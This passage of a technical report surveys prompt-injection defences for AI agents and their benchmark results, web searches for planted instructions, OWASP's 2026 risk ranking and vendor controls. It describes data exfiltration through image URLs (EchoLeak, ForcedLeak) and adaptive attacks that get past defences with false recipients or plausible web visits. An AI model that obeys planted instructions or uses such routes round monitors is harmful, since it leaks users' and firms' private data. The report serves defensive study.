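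Many of the failures were refusals that the policy was designed to produce. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of tasks require the agent to choose its steps from data it has just read, compared with 10% or less in the other two settings. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and an injection also works by getting the agent to follow instructions in the data it reads. The software cannot distinguish legitimate instructions from injected ones, so it blocks the payment.

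The model's own mistakes caused other failures. It confused variable names, and in one Slack task it requested a list of channels it didn't need, which brought untrusted text into the context and blocked the next step. It also passed one test for a doubtful reason. The user had asked it to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction, and it classified a payment as suspicious by the amount alone, without opening the description, so it never triggered a restriction.

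Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES on 20 May as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework. In its example, an agent that sorts public bug reports can read a private file, but FIDES then blocks it from posting a public comment because its context contains private data. Developers can instead have FIDES ask a person for approval.

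The released version treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets to label the sales database, the software will let customer records through. Microsoft acknowledges this and has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted.

### Testing what caused a call

CaMeL and FIDES treat outside text as a possible influence even if it had no effect. Two newer defences try to detect an actual effect by running the model again with the outside text altered and checking whether it still proposes the same call. If a lookup of "Larkfield Bakery" appears both times, the employee's question probably led to it. If the phone number appears in the lookup only when the model reads the original notes field, the notes probably caused the leak.

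AttriGuard, published in March 2026, performs this test before every tool call. It reruns the agent with the same earlier actions but with outside text that another model has rewritten. The rewriting preserves the facts but turns structured data into sentences and direct requests into neutral descriptions. The software then checks whether the agent proposes the original call again. If the tool and arguments match exactly, the call goes ahead. If only the tool matches, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. If the tool doesn't appear at all, the software blocks the call and warns the agent.

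He and colleagues report that none of the fixed attacks they tried on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard in their main comparison with other defences. Ordinary utility was usually close to that of an undefended agent, but on Llama 3.3 70B it fell by about 20% in the travel setting. Travel tasks can need as many as 18 tool calls, and the two runs can differ for harmless reasons at each one. AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended agent and, on Llama, used about twice as many tokens.

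The researchers then built an automated attacker using knowledge of how the defence worked, and allowed it up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no more successes. In all the successful cases, the attack's goal was to make the agent visit a particular website, which could pass for a reasonable part of the user's task. The test cannot detect an attack when the agent might plausibly have taken the same step for its user.

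AttriGuard's evaluation also excluded 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases as out of scope, either because the attack changed only the agent's written answer or because the user had asked the agent to follow the untrusted document. The first exclusion matters because AttriGuard checks only tool calls, and a written answer can also leak data. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in Copilot's answer.

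AgentSentry, first published in February 2026, applies a similar test each time a tool returns a result. It saves the agent's state and can compare the agent's next step under four conditions. The outside text is either original or cleaned, and it is paired with either the user's request or a fixed question about whether the text is trying to direct the agent. AgentSentry raises an alarm if the agent no longer proposes the same action once the suspicious passages are removed and the user's request is kept. It also looks for changes across three successive tool results, because planted text may take effect long after the agent reads it.

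After an alarm, AgentSentry removes the suspicious passages and lets the agent continue, which accounts for much of its utility. In AgentDojo's workspace setting, the agent under attack completed 92% of tasks this way, compared with 55% when the software stopped at each alarm.

Zhang and colleagues ran 949 attack cases on each of three models, and none succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for each model's attack success rate extends up to 0.39%, provided future attacks resemble the ones tested. On average, the agents completed 76% of tasks under attack. The defence wrongly intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. It also made harmless tasks take 2.2 times as long and use 2.5 times as many tokens.

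The defence did worse in tests designed to be harder. In longer tasks, where planted text took effect later, stayed in the agent's memory or arrived in pieces, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. The researchers also designed 36 attacks around the defence's own methods. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two also worked on the defended one, both by supplying a false recipient as an ordinary fact. Removing instructions leaves a false fact in place, but a rule that the recipient must come from a trusted source would have blocked both calls, provided the sources were labelled correctly.

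A later version of the AgentSentry paper also tests AttriGuard, with less favourable results than its creators reported. Average attack success was between 1.5% and 7.3% on the three models, and AttriGuard intervened wrongly in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. In the longer tasks, 71 of 96 attacks got past it. The two sets of figures don't directly conflict, because the models were different and AttriGuard's creators had excluded some cases. Still, an attack success rate of zero in tests by a defence's own creators is weak evidence that it will stop attacks elsewhere, and this applies to AgentSentry too.

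### Format checks

None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of schema validation by adding a format check to an otherwise unchanged agent and counting the leaks. Rahman and Kim's main experiments give some indirect evidence. Their agent produced a structured action with a web address and a piece of text, and the leaks occurred in actions that the software could read normally. A check on field names and value types would not have blocked them.

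Narrower output formats ought to give more protection. Costa and colleagues rank output types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A field with k permitted values carries at most log₂ k bits per answer, which is one bit for yes or no and about eight for a list of 250 countries. But the researchers left such restricted answers out of the version of FIDES they tested, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so their results don't measure how well restricting answers works.

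Correct formatting seems to help agents finish their work. In He and colleagues' tests, the newer fine-tuned model completed 78% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% for the standard Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers attribute most of the difference to better-formed tool calls, since the standard model often made small errors, such as leaving out a closing bracket. A developer who sees this benefit from format checking might wrongly conclude that it also made the agent more secure.

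### Security, utility and human approval

He et al. tested several kinds of defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash under the same conditions, which makes the trade-off easier to see. One defence, IPIGuard, plans the order of tool calls in advance but lets the agent make extra calls that only read data.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Seconds per task |
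|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | Not reported | 11 |
| A model that deletes planted instructions | 54.4% | 0.5% | 29.5% | 21 |
| IPIGuard | 73.9% | 3.4% | Not reported | 103 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 6.6% | 32 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | Not reported | 165 |

Deleting planted instructions protects agents well with little loss of utility, but the protection weakens when attackers adapt. AttriGuard holds up much better against adaptive attackers, though it has no formal guarantee. CaMeL's protection comes from its structure, so more persuasive planted text should not help an attacker add a step to the plan, but CaMeL completes about a third less work than the undefended agent. Utility also depends on factors unrelated to security. IPIGuard had higher utility than the undefended agent partly because its fixed order of calls stopped Gemini from pausing to ask users what time it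 was.

How much a strict design limits an agent depends heavily on the job. The support agent can decide to read a record, look up a company and compare two numbers before it sees any outside text, so a fixed plan should reduce its accuracy only a little. The same design would constantly block an assistant that works through a stranger's list of requests.

Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual way of measuring how strict checks affect an agent's usefulness. Tests typically require an agent with strict checks to finish its tasks without human help, then compare it with an undefended agent that may do anything without asking. In practice, developers often require a person's approval for risky actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, can read data by itself in Microsoft's code editor but asks the user before making other tool calls. The researchers therefore count how many approvals an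 agent needs. Strict checks can reduce that number because the software needs to ask only about calls it cannot clear by rule, a benefit that task completion alone does not show.

On AgentDojo, basic information-flow checks reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Prudentia, the researchers' extension of FIDES, gives the planning model the rules that the software will enforce, so that the model can avoid unnecessary violations. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, a web-browsing benchmark where every task has steps that the agent can choose without reading untrusted data.

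Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a document instead of each action. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of ten times, and the agent carries out all the tasks. But the software then relabels the email as trusted, so a user who overlooks a planted instruction removes the restriction that would have stopped it.

These experiments do not test whether people would notice an attack. Kolluri and colleagues ran their agents without attacks and assumed that a person would approve the calls needed to finish each task. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts can cause "confirmation fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them, and that attackers can deceive the person as well as the model. Fewer prompts might help people pay attention, but the number of approvals does not measure whether they do.

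Evidence on human approval is also thin. A useful test would mix a few hostile requests into a normal day's approvals and record how many of them people approve. The wording of the approval request would probably affect the result. Microsoft says that its approval requests do not show users the full set of labels behind a refusal, so an employee might learn that a comment contains private data without learning where the data came from. He et al. suggest that AttriGuard could ask for confirmation instead of blocking a suspicious call. This would allow some legitimate tasks to continue, but it would leave the final decision to a person, and none of these studies has measured how often people decide wrongly.

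## Attacks in the wild, incident records and expert votes

Learning what real attackers do requires evidence from outside the laboratory, where researchers decide how often and how hard to attack an agent. Google searched an archive of public web pages for planted instructions and found mostly pranks, marketing and attempts to keep AI agents away, with a few crude attempts to steal data. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten in OWASP's 2026 list on recorded incidents alone, but security practitioners voted it the top risk.

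### Google's search of the public web

Google used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of the English-speaking web. Each snapshot covers 2 to 3 billion pages, most of them static. The archive includes blogs, forums and comments, but it lacks most social media because it skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling.

A program first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified the suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The phrase search alone would have been misleading because most of what it found was harmless, such as research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them.

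Most of the genuine injections would have done little damage. Some told AI assistants to change their tone. Others asked for extra context in a summary, which Google considers benign. Some tried to make assistants recommend one business over its competitors. Marketing software apparently generated one of the more elaborate examples. Some site owners tried to keep agents out, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading.

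The malicious examples included commands to delete every file on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Only a small number were attempts to steal data, and Google's example of these was a website author's experiment. Google did not see significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the page counts, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would be much harder to dismiss. Even 3,300 pages would be fewer than two in every million. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not say whether it allowed for that. The category combines vandalism with data theft, so attempted theft may have grown faster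 or slower than 32%, or not at all.

The search method also limits the finding that attackers lacked skill. Google acknowledges that its search may miss uncommon wording, and a skilled attacker has good reason to avoid the best-known phrases. The archive also contains no private email or sales enquiries, which carried the planted text in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. The search is fairly good evidence that few capable attackers were leaving recognisable instructions on public pages, but it provides little evidence about attackers who send their text directly to a chosen company.

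### Organised tools and confirmed thefts

Forcepoint, a security company, ran a separate search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, which it thought suggested "organized tooling" more than isolated experiments.

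Such tools would matter because they let people with little skill use the work of someone more skilled. But shared wording only shows that the text had a common source, which could be a criminal's tool, an example copied from a security blog, or marketing software like the kind Google found. Templates also make page counts harder to interpret. One person can put the same text on a thousand pages, so a 32% rise in the count need not mean 32% more attackers.

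The planted pages and the tools for producing them that these searches found are partial evidence about the number of texts that attackers plant (N in the earlier formula for expected leaks). They don't show whether any agent read those texts or leaked data. Confirming a theft would require evidence that the data reached the attacker, such as a record of the outgoing request in the victim's logs, which a search of web pages cannot provide.

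Google attributes the low level of activity to two things: indirect injection seemed exotic and difficult, and even a compromised AI system often failed to carry out the malicious action. Google expects attempts to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers have begun using agents to automate their work, which makes attacks cheaper.

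### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

OWASP ranked the risks in its earlier lists by practitioners' votes alone. When it announced the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) said hundreds of experts had contributed and the research drew on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". Steve Wilson, who founded and co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 records (86%) contained enough detail.

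The vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that one noisy year of data could otherwise override practitioners' collective judgment. They consider a quarter enough to move a risk noticeably when the vote and the record are far apart, but too little for imperfect data to rewrite the list. In symbols:

```
score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents
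```

Suppose both parts run from 0 to 1. A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents would score 0.75. A rival with the highest possible incident score would need a vote score above two-thirds to overtake it. A risk can therefore come first with almost no support from the incident record, as long as no rival comes close in the vote. That seems to be what happened with prompt injection, so its first place is evidence of what practitioners believe, but it does not independently confirm that they are right.

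Respan, a company that sells testing for AI agents, has matched the categories across all three editions. Some had different names in earlier years.

| Risk in the 2026 list | What it covers | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaching an unauthorised channel | 6 | 2 | 2 |
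| Excessive agency | Damage made possible by too many tools, permissions or freedoms | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data or components from other suppliers | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with data that a model learns from or retrieves | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs or interrupts the service | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | False output that a person or program relies on | 9 | 9 | 7 |
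| Hidden context exposure | Disclosure of instructions and other context not meant for users | None | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects text for a model | None | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Output that reaches other software without adequate checks | 2 | 5 | 10 |

OWASP also uses the ranks as identifiers. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 but means unbounded consumption in 2026, so a security questionnaire that cites it needs to give the year.

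An "incident" recorded in a vulnerability database may have no victim. EchoLeak has an entry in the public catalogue, though its finders knew of no customers who had been harmed. A separate public dataset, *genai incidents*, includes disclosed vulnerabilities, research demonstrations and red-team findings alongside real attacks. OWASP's 6,639 sorted records are therefore not a count of thefts or injuries, and differences between categories will partly reflect how often researchers look for each kind of flaw and publish what they find.

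### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to prevent prompt injection, so that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a company that sells security testing, reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". On this view, the count is low partly because firms put money and effort into defence, and it would rise if they stopped.

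This is plausible. AI companies have trained their models to resist injections, and Microsoft and Salesforce fixed the leaks that researchers reported to them. A ranking meant to guide spending can also reasonably reflect how bad a risk would be without defences, since a firm that neglected them would face that risk.

But Steve Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them. If so, the models' own defences should be stopping a shrinking share of attacks, and incidents should be increasing. Both claims could be true if safeguards outside the model stop most attacks, or if few attackers use the newest techniques. In the second case, defence would explain less of the low incident count than OWASP suggests.

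Google's search helps somewhat here because it looked at planted text before any agent had read it. Defences make attacks fail, but they don't remove instructions from strangers' websites, though they may discourage people from planting them. A scarcity of capable attempts on public pages therefore suggests that the low count is partly due to a lack of serious attackers. A better test would compare well-defended firms with poorly defended ones that face similar attacks. If OWASP is right, the poorly defended firms should have far more incidents, provided they notice them.

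Companies may well not notice leaks like EchoLeak and RovoBlast, because such leaks leave few obvious traces. A company that does discover a leak in an agent it built for itself may have nowhere to record it, because vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many customers use. The databases would therefore omit many of the agents that worry Willison most, those that people assemble themselves.

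Under-reporting affects every category, so it would lower prompt injection's position in the incident record only if injections go unreported more often than other failures. They probably do, because a user can see a wrong answer on the screen but sees almost nothing when an image request carries a phone number. Misinformation has the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. Invicti describes this gap as the widest in the list.

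Invicti attributes that gap to practitioners who still think of chatbots, whose mistakes stay in the chat window. A wrong answer can now trigger an action. In Invicti's example, a programming assistant reports a critical flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The voters may have a blind spot, but greater visibility would also inflate the count, and both explanations could be true.

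Misclassification could also hide injections. EchoLeak began with planted text, disclosed private data and depended on inadequate checks of the model's output, so it fits at least three of OWASP's categories. If a classifier gave each record a single label based on the harm done, EchoLeak would count as sensitive information disclosure. That category came second, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' views of it closely matched the incidents. Some of its records may have started as injections that nobody identified.

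The project also left out 1,075 records that lacked enough detail. They make up 14% of the collection, more than the average share of about 10% for each of ten categories. If most of them were injections, they could move prompt injection well into the top ten. There is no particular reason to expect that, but leaks with poorly understood causes would be more likely than most to be left out for lack of detail.

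The remaining possibility is that harm from prompt injection really is rarer than experts think. Practitioners regularly see successful demonstrations but few reports of failed ones. Many also have a financial interest in the subject. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*, notes that Steve Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. OWASP's announcement quotes executives from five other security companies. Financial interest gives practitioners a reason to make AI risks in general seem serious, but it doesn't explain why prompt injection comes first, since a security company could sell protection against almost any entry on the list.

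Successful thefts by prompt injection have probably been rare so far, judging by Google's search and the lack of known victims in the disclosed product cases. The voters could still be right, because practitioners can consider not only past incidents but also attacks that have become possible and that few criminals have yet found worthwhile. How much weight the vote deserves depends on whether attackers' costs fall as Google expects, and one year of records is too little to tell whether they will.

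### Why excessive agency rose

Excessive agency means that an application lets a model do damage when its output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. Respan gives the example of a tool that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send mail. Another is a connection meant only for reading data whose account can also change and delete it. The support agent would have the same problem if its database account could edit customers' plans.

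The category rose from sixth to third as developers gave models more to do. Jeremy London, an engineering director at Keeper Security, told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first drew up the list. By 2026, agents with lasting memory, file access and the ability to carry out many steps were normal, and they can do more damage than the earlier applications even if they are no easier to fool.

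In this case, the incidents supported the vote. Zenity's Michael Bargury, quoted in OWASP's announcement, says that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Respan says they agree most clearly on sensitive information disclosure. On either account, the evidence for moving excessive agency up is better than the evidence for keeping prompt injection first.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disputes the category's rank. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security flaws, and that restricting it could make it less secure. He also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent produces it afresh each time it runs. The first point may hold for an agent that maintains software, but the support agent gains nothing from permission to change prices. The second is a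 good objection to reviewing an agent once and then trusting it. It has less force against inspecting each call as the agent makes it, because that does not require predicting what the agent will do.

### Why a lower rank does not make output checks less important

Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop in the 2026 list, after falling from second to fifth in the previous edition. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell "because everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe." The ranks alone cannot prove that, because they show only the order of the risks. All five categories that ranked below it in 2025 have overtaken it, but two of them, hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses, each dropped a place. They could have passed it because they became more urgent or because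 voters came to worry less about output handling. A category can also fall to last place while its danger stays the same or grows.

OWASP also broadened the category in the year it fell. According to Invicti, it now explicitly includes programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's output, which is how images carried data out in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. It also covers command-line windows and programming tools that act on control characters in the output, and Respan adds insecure code written by AI assistants. Checking images still matters despite the category's drop, because they are one of the best-documented routes for carrying data out.

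OWASP ranks risks, not defences, and one defence can reduce several risks. When the support agent proposed a lookup containing Joan Pell's name, the call could have come from a prompt injection. It would have counted as sensitive information disclosure, because the 2026 list treats tool-call arguments as a possible channel for disclosure, as Respan explains. It would also have counted as improper output handling if nothing had checked the argument, and as excessive agency if the agent had never needed the contact field. Comparing the "company" argument with the name in the sales record would stop the leak whichever heading applied, so the value of that check depends on the first, second and third entries in the list as well as the tenth.

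OWASP has also moved some agent risks to a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, announced in December 2025. The first list covers models used as components of an application, and the new one covers models that act through tools and memory, although Respan notes that many real incidents fall on the boundary. A low rank in the first list does not show how much output checks matter for an agent that can call outside services.

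### From system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

The 2026 list replaces "system prompt leakage" with "hidden context exposure", which covers everything an application puts in the context but does not intend the user to see. SC Media mentions developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information as well as the system prompt. In the support agent, this would include the lookup tool's description and any internal pricing document the software retrieved. Because the new category is broader, its fall from seventh to eighth does not show that leaked system prompts have become less of a problem.

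Invicti reports that the list describes this exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, with severity ranging from informational to critical. If a stranger learned the small-business plan's 50-staff limit, the firm would lose nothing, since it presumably advertises the limit. Learning the names and fields of the agent's tools would help the stranger write a more precise injection. An API key left in the context would be much more serious, because whoever obtained it could use the lookup service in the firm's name without fooling the agent again.

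## Published guidance and the checks vendors describe

OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the model's context. Most guidance on agents similarly assumes that planted text will eventually fool the model, and recommends using ordinary software to limit the damage. This guidance is good evidence of what security professionals believe and what vendors say they do, but weak evidence that a particular check works, because it rarely includes test results.

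### Model output as untrusted input

In its 2025 entry on improper output handling, OWASP recommends that developers validate a model's output as they would any user's input, and also encode it. Encoding rewrites an acceptable value so that the receiving program reads it as plain text, which means the right encoding depends on the receiver.

Suppose the lookup service returns a firm called "Pell & Son's <Bakery>". The support agent repeats the name in its answer, searches the customer database for it, and runs a command to create a folder for it.

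```
Web page:        Pell &amp; Son's &lt;Bakery&gt;
Database query:  SELECT plan FROM customers WHERE name = ?
                 (the name travels separately, as a value)
Shell command:   the name is one argument, never pasted into the command line
```

Without encoding, a browser would read the part in angle brackets as markup. In a database query built by joining text, the apostrophe would end the name early. In a shell, the program that runs typed commands, an ampersand separates commands. The browser-safe version would be worse in a shell because it adds semicolons, which also separate commands.

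OWASP also recommends a Content Security Policy, which a website uses to limit where the browser may load scripts and other material from. This gives some protection if the encoding fails. The list of allowed image sources that researchers got around in EchoLeak was a policy of this kind.

Encoding does not stop a command that is harmful even when the receiver interprets it correctly. In one OWASP scenario, a user asks for a query that deletes every table in a database, and the model writes it. The query is well formed, so protection has to come from a database account that lacks permission to delete tables, or from software that refuses such queries.

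A valid API call to the wrong recipient is the same kind of problem. If the support agent had an email tool, it could send a message to a stranger using a well-formed address and only harmless characters. Of the seven measures OWASP recommends in the entry, only the Content Security Policy restricts destinations, and it applies only in the browser. A developer could validate the recipient too, but OWASP doesn't suggest this in the entry.

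The 2026 edition comes closer. Respan reports that the edition's entry on excessive agency recommends sending privileged calls through a deterministic policy engine, which rechecks their purpose and arguments just before they run. A developer who read only the entry on output handling could miss this recommendation.

Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security-testing company's summary, adds that OWASP wants tools to run with the user's permissions instead of the agent's. This stops employees from using the agent to reach records they can't open themselves. It helps less against indirect injection, because support staff are usually allowed to read customer records, and an agent running with their permissions can still send those records out.

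Government bodies have adopted the same advice. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insecure output handling* recommends checking formats, encoding output, never executing it automatically and logging tool calls. Its description of the weakness closely follows OWASP's, so the two documents should not count as fully independent opinions.

### OpenAI's checks on links

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed description of one check on where ChatGPT sends requests. In January 2026 it explained that ChatGPT does not rely on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

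ChatGPT checks the exact address instead. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses, much as a search engine does, and has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before the agent automatically loads a page or image, software looks for its address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, the agent may load it, because the address existed independently of the conversation. If not, the software either has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

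This provenance check avoids some problems with allow-lists. The images in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak went through approved domains, but their addresses contained the stolen data, so a public index would almost certainly not have listed those addresses.

Many harmless addresses are new too. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a link to a car-search site with the user's city in the address, which is useful but also reveals the user's city to the site. For sites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link. The method would be of little use for the support agent's lookups, since requests to a private API don't normally appear in a public index.

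OpenAI aims to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a URL, and says only that a public URL is "much less likely" to contain such data. A page whose URL passes the check may still mislead the user or contain harmful instructions. Data in the body of an email needs a different check.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains the reasoning behind these checks. The company compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds. In an agent, OpenAI looks for a "source", a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party.

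OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. When an attack persuades the model, Safe Url, OpenAI's check on outgoing information, asks the user to approve the request or blocks it. The same check covers page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox, which asks the user for consent if it detects unexpected communication.

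The only success rate in the March account is for an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack used a planted email and worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. OpenAI gives no figure for how often Safe Url misses a leak, or how often people approve one. The statement that most known attacks fail offers limited reassurance, because the cases OpenAI knows of would not include a leak that nobody noticed.

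### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's three-ingredient argument. Until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

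Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking or a customer's plan. Including it addresses the criticism that Willison's version covers only leaks. Meta also allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions or they are subject to another reliable check.

The rule is less strict than it looks, because limiting a property can count as removing it. In Meta's example, an email assistant that can write only to trusted recipients no longer has property C, even though it still sends email. The protection then depends on the list of recipients. For web requests, Meta suggests that a travel assistant visit only URLs returned by trusted sources, not ones it has constructed. This is close to OpenAI's approach.

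The rule applies to each session, so developers can split a task between sessions. The support agent has all three properties, but the firm could let one session query the lookup service using only the company name the employee typed. Software would then pass the staff count, as a number, to a second session that reads the sales record and cannot contact anyone outside the firm. A stranger could still supply a false count, but text in the notes field could no longer cause a phone number to be sent to the lookup service.

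Meta also describes changing an agent's properties while it runs. The agent first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. It must not regain that ability because text planted by an attacker may still be in its context.

Some criticism concerns how Meta presented the rule. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe". That label is too strong, because an agent with A and C could post a stranger's message in the firm's name, and one with B and C could delete the wrong records by mistake. Meta is more careful in its text, where it says the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges and warns that users may blindly confirm a request.

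Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but "not enough". It objects that the restrictions limit what an agent can do, and that asking for human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". It recommends mapping each workflow and its particular threats. That is sensible, but a developer would still have to choose between restricting the agent and interrupting the user.

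### Industry and government frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, drew on its members' security experts for its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The brief divides controls into deterministic ones, such as limits on network access, and probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that flag attacks. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone, but says deterministic controls by themselves may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness, so it recommends combining the two.

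The Forum gives deployers, the firms that offer agents to users, a fairly conventional list of duties. They should isolate the agent, limit its permissions, validate its inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs for investigations. For email, it suggests restricting outgoing messages to approved recipients.

The brief has 30 footnotes, which can make its advice look better tested than it is. Some cite experiments, including Gray Swan's competition on indirect injection. But the Forum cites Meta's article to support restricting an agent to two of the three ingredients, and OpenAI's to support checking links, and neither company reports testing its control. The Forum also says that with CaMeL, untrusted data "cannot silently hijack commands", but it omits the holes that *The LLMbda Calculus* reported.

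Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes NIST's plan for "control overlays", including ones for single-agent and multi-agent systems. An overlay adapts a catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-53, already covers least privilege and information flow, so an overlay could explain how to apply those controls to tool calls.

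CIO Dive reports that in January 2026 NIST gave companies and researchers 60 days to send examples and recommendations on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common request, made by Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi among others, was to extend existing frameworks instead of building a new one. These companies know the existing frameworks well and would bear much of the cost of a new one. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that NIST has since published an analysis calling for overlays, but gives the document's designation only as hearsay. A firm building the support agent in late 2026 would therefore find more detailed advice on individual tool calls from OWASP and the vendors.

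### The Agent Control Standard

Developers can't easily follow guidance to check every call if the agent platform offers nowhere to put the check. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), which its creators donated to OWASP in 2026, addresses this by defining "hooks", points at which a platform hands control to outside software while the agent runs (OWASP, *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*). A company could then apply one policy to agents from several suppliers.

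In the support agent, a hook just before the lookup would pass the proposed call to a separate checker. The checker could allow, deny or modify the call, according to 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*. With a suitable policy, it could remove Joan Pell's name from the "company" field and let the rest through. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, an article by a contributor, says a simple deployment can implement a small mandatory core and add layers for tracking data or keeping an inventory of components.

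The standard does not supply the policy, so the firm has to write it. The project's documents call the checker a "Guardian Agent". The strength of its protection depends on how it is built, and one built on a language model might be fooled too.

The Agent Control Standard is also new. In a public copy of its repository, the roadmap lists a working agent that supports "deny" and "modify" as planned for version 3, though this may have changed since. Buyers should check which version a product implements, because a platform that only reports calls cannot block them.

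Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials. It defines eight points for applying policies and covers what should happen if the policy software fails, since a check that lets calls through whenever it crashes offers little protection. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a related toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Before a tool runs, the toolkit allows the call, denies it, or requires approval.

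### Recommended controls and their evidence

| Control | Recommendation | Who recommends it | Test of the control cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | Validate values and encode them for the receiving program | OWASP, Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | OWASP's 2025 entry: no, only incidents and technical articles |
| Destination | Load only addresses already public, or send only to trusted recipients | OpenAI, Meta, Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI links to a technical paper but gives no failure rate; Meta: no; the Forum cites both companies |
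| Permissions | Give the agent only the access its task needs | OWASP, as summarised by Citadelo, Meta, Frontier Model Forum | Meta and the Forum: no |
| Human approval | Ask before high-impact actions or suspicious transfers | OpenAI, Meta, Frontier Model Forum | No; the Forum asks for research on user fatigue |
| Logging | Record outputs and actions, and look for unusual patterns | OWASP, Frontier Model Forum | No |

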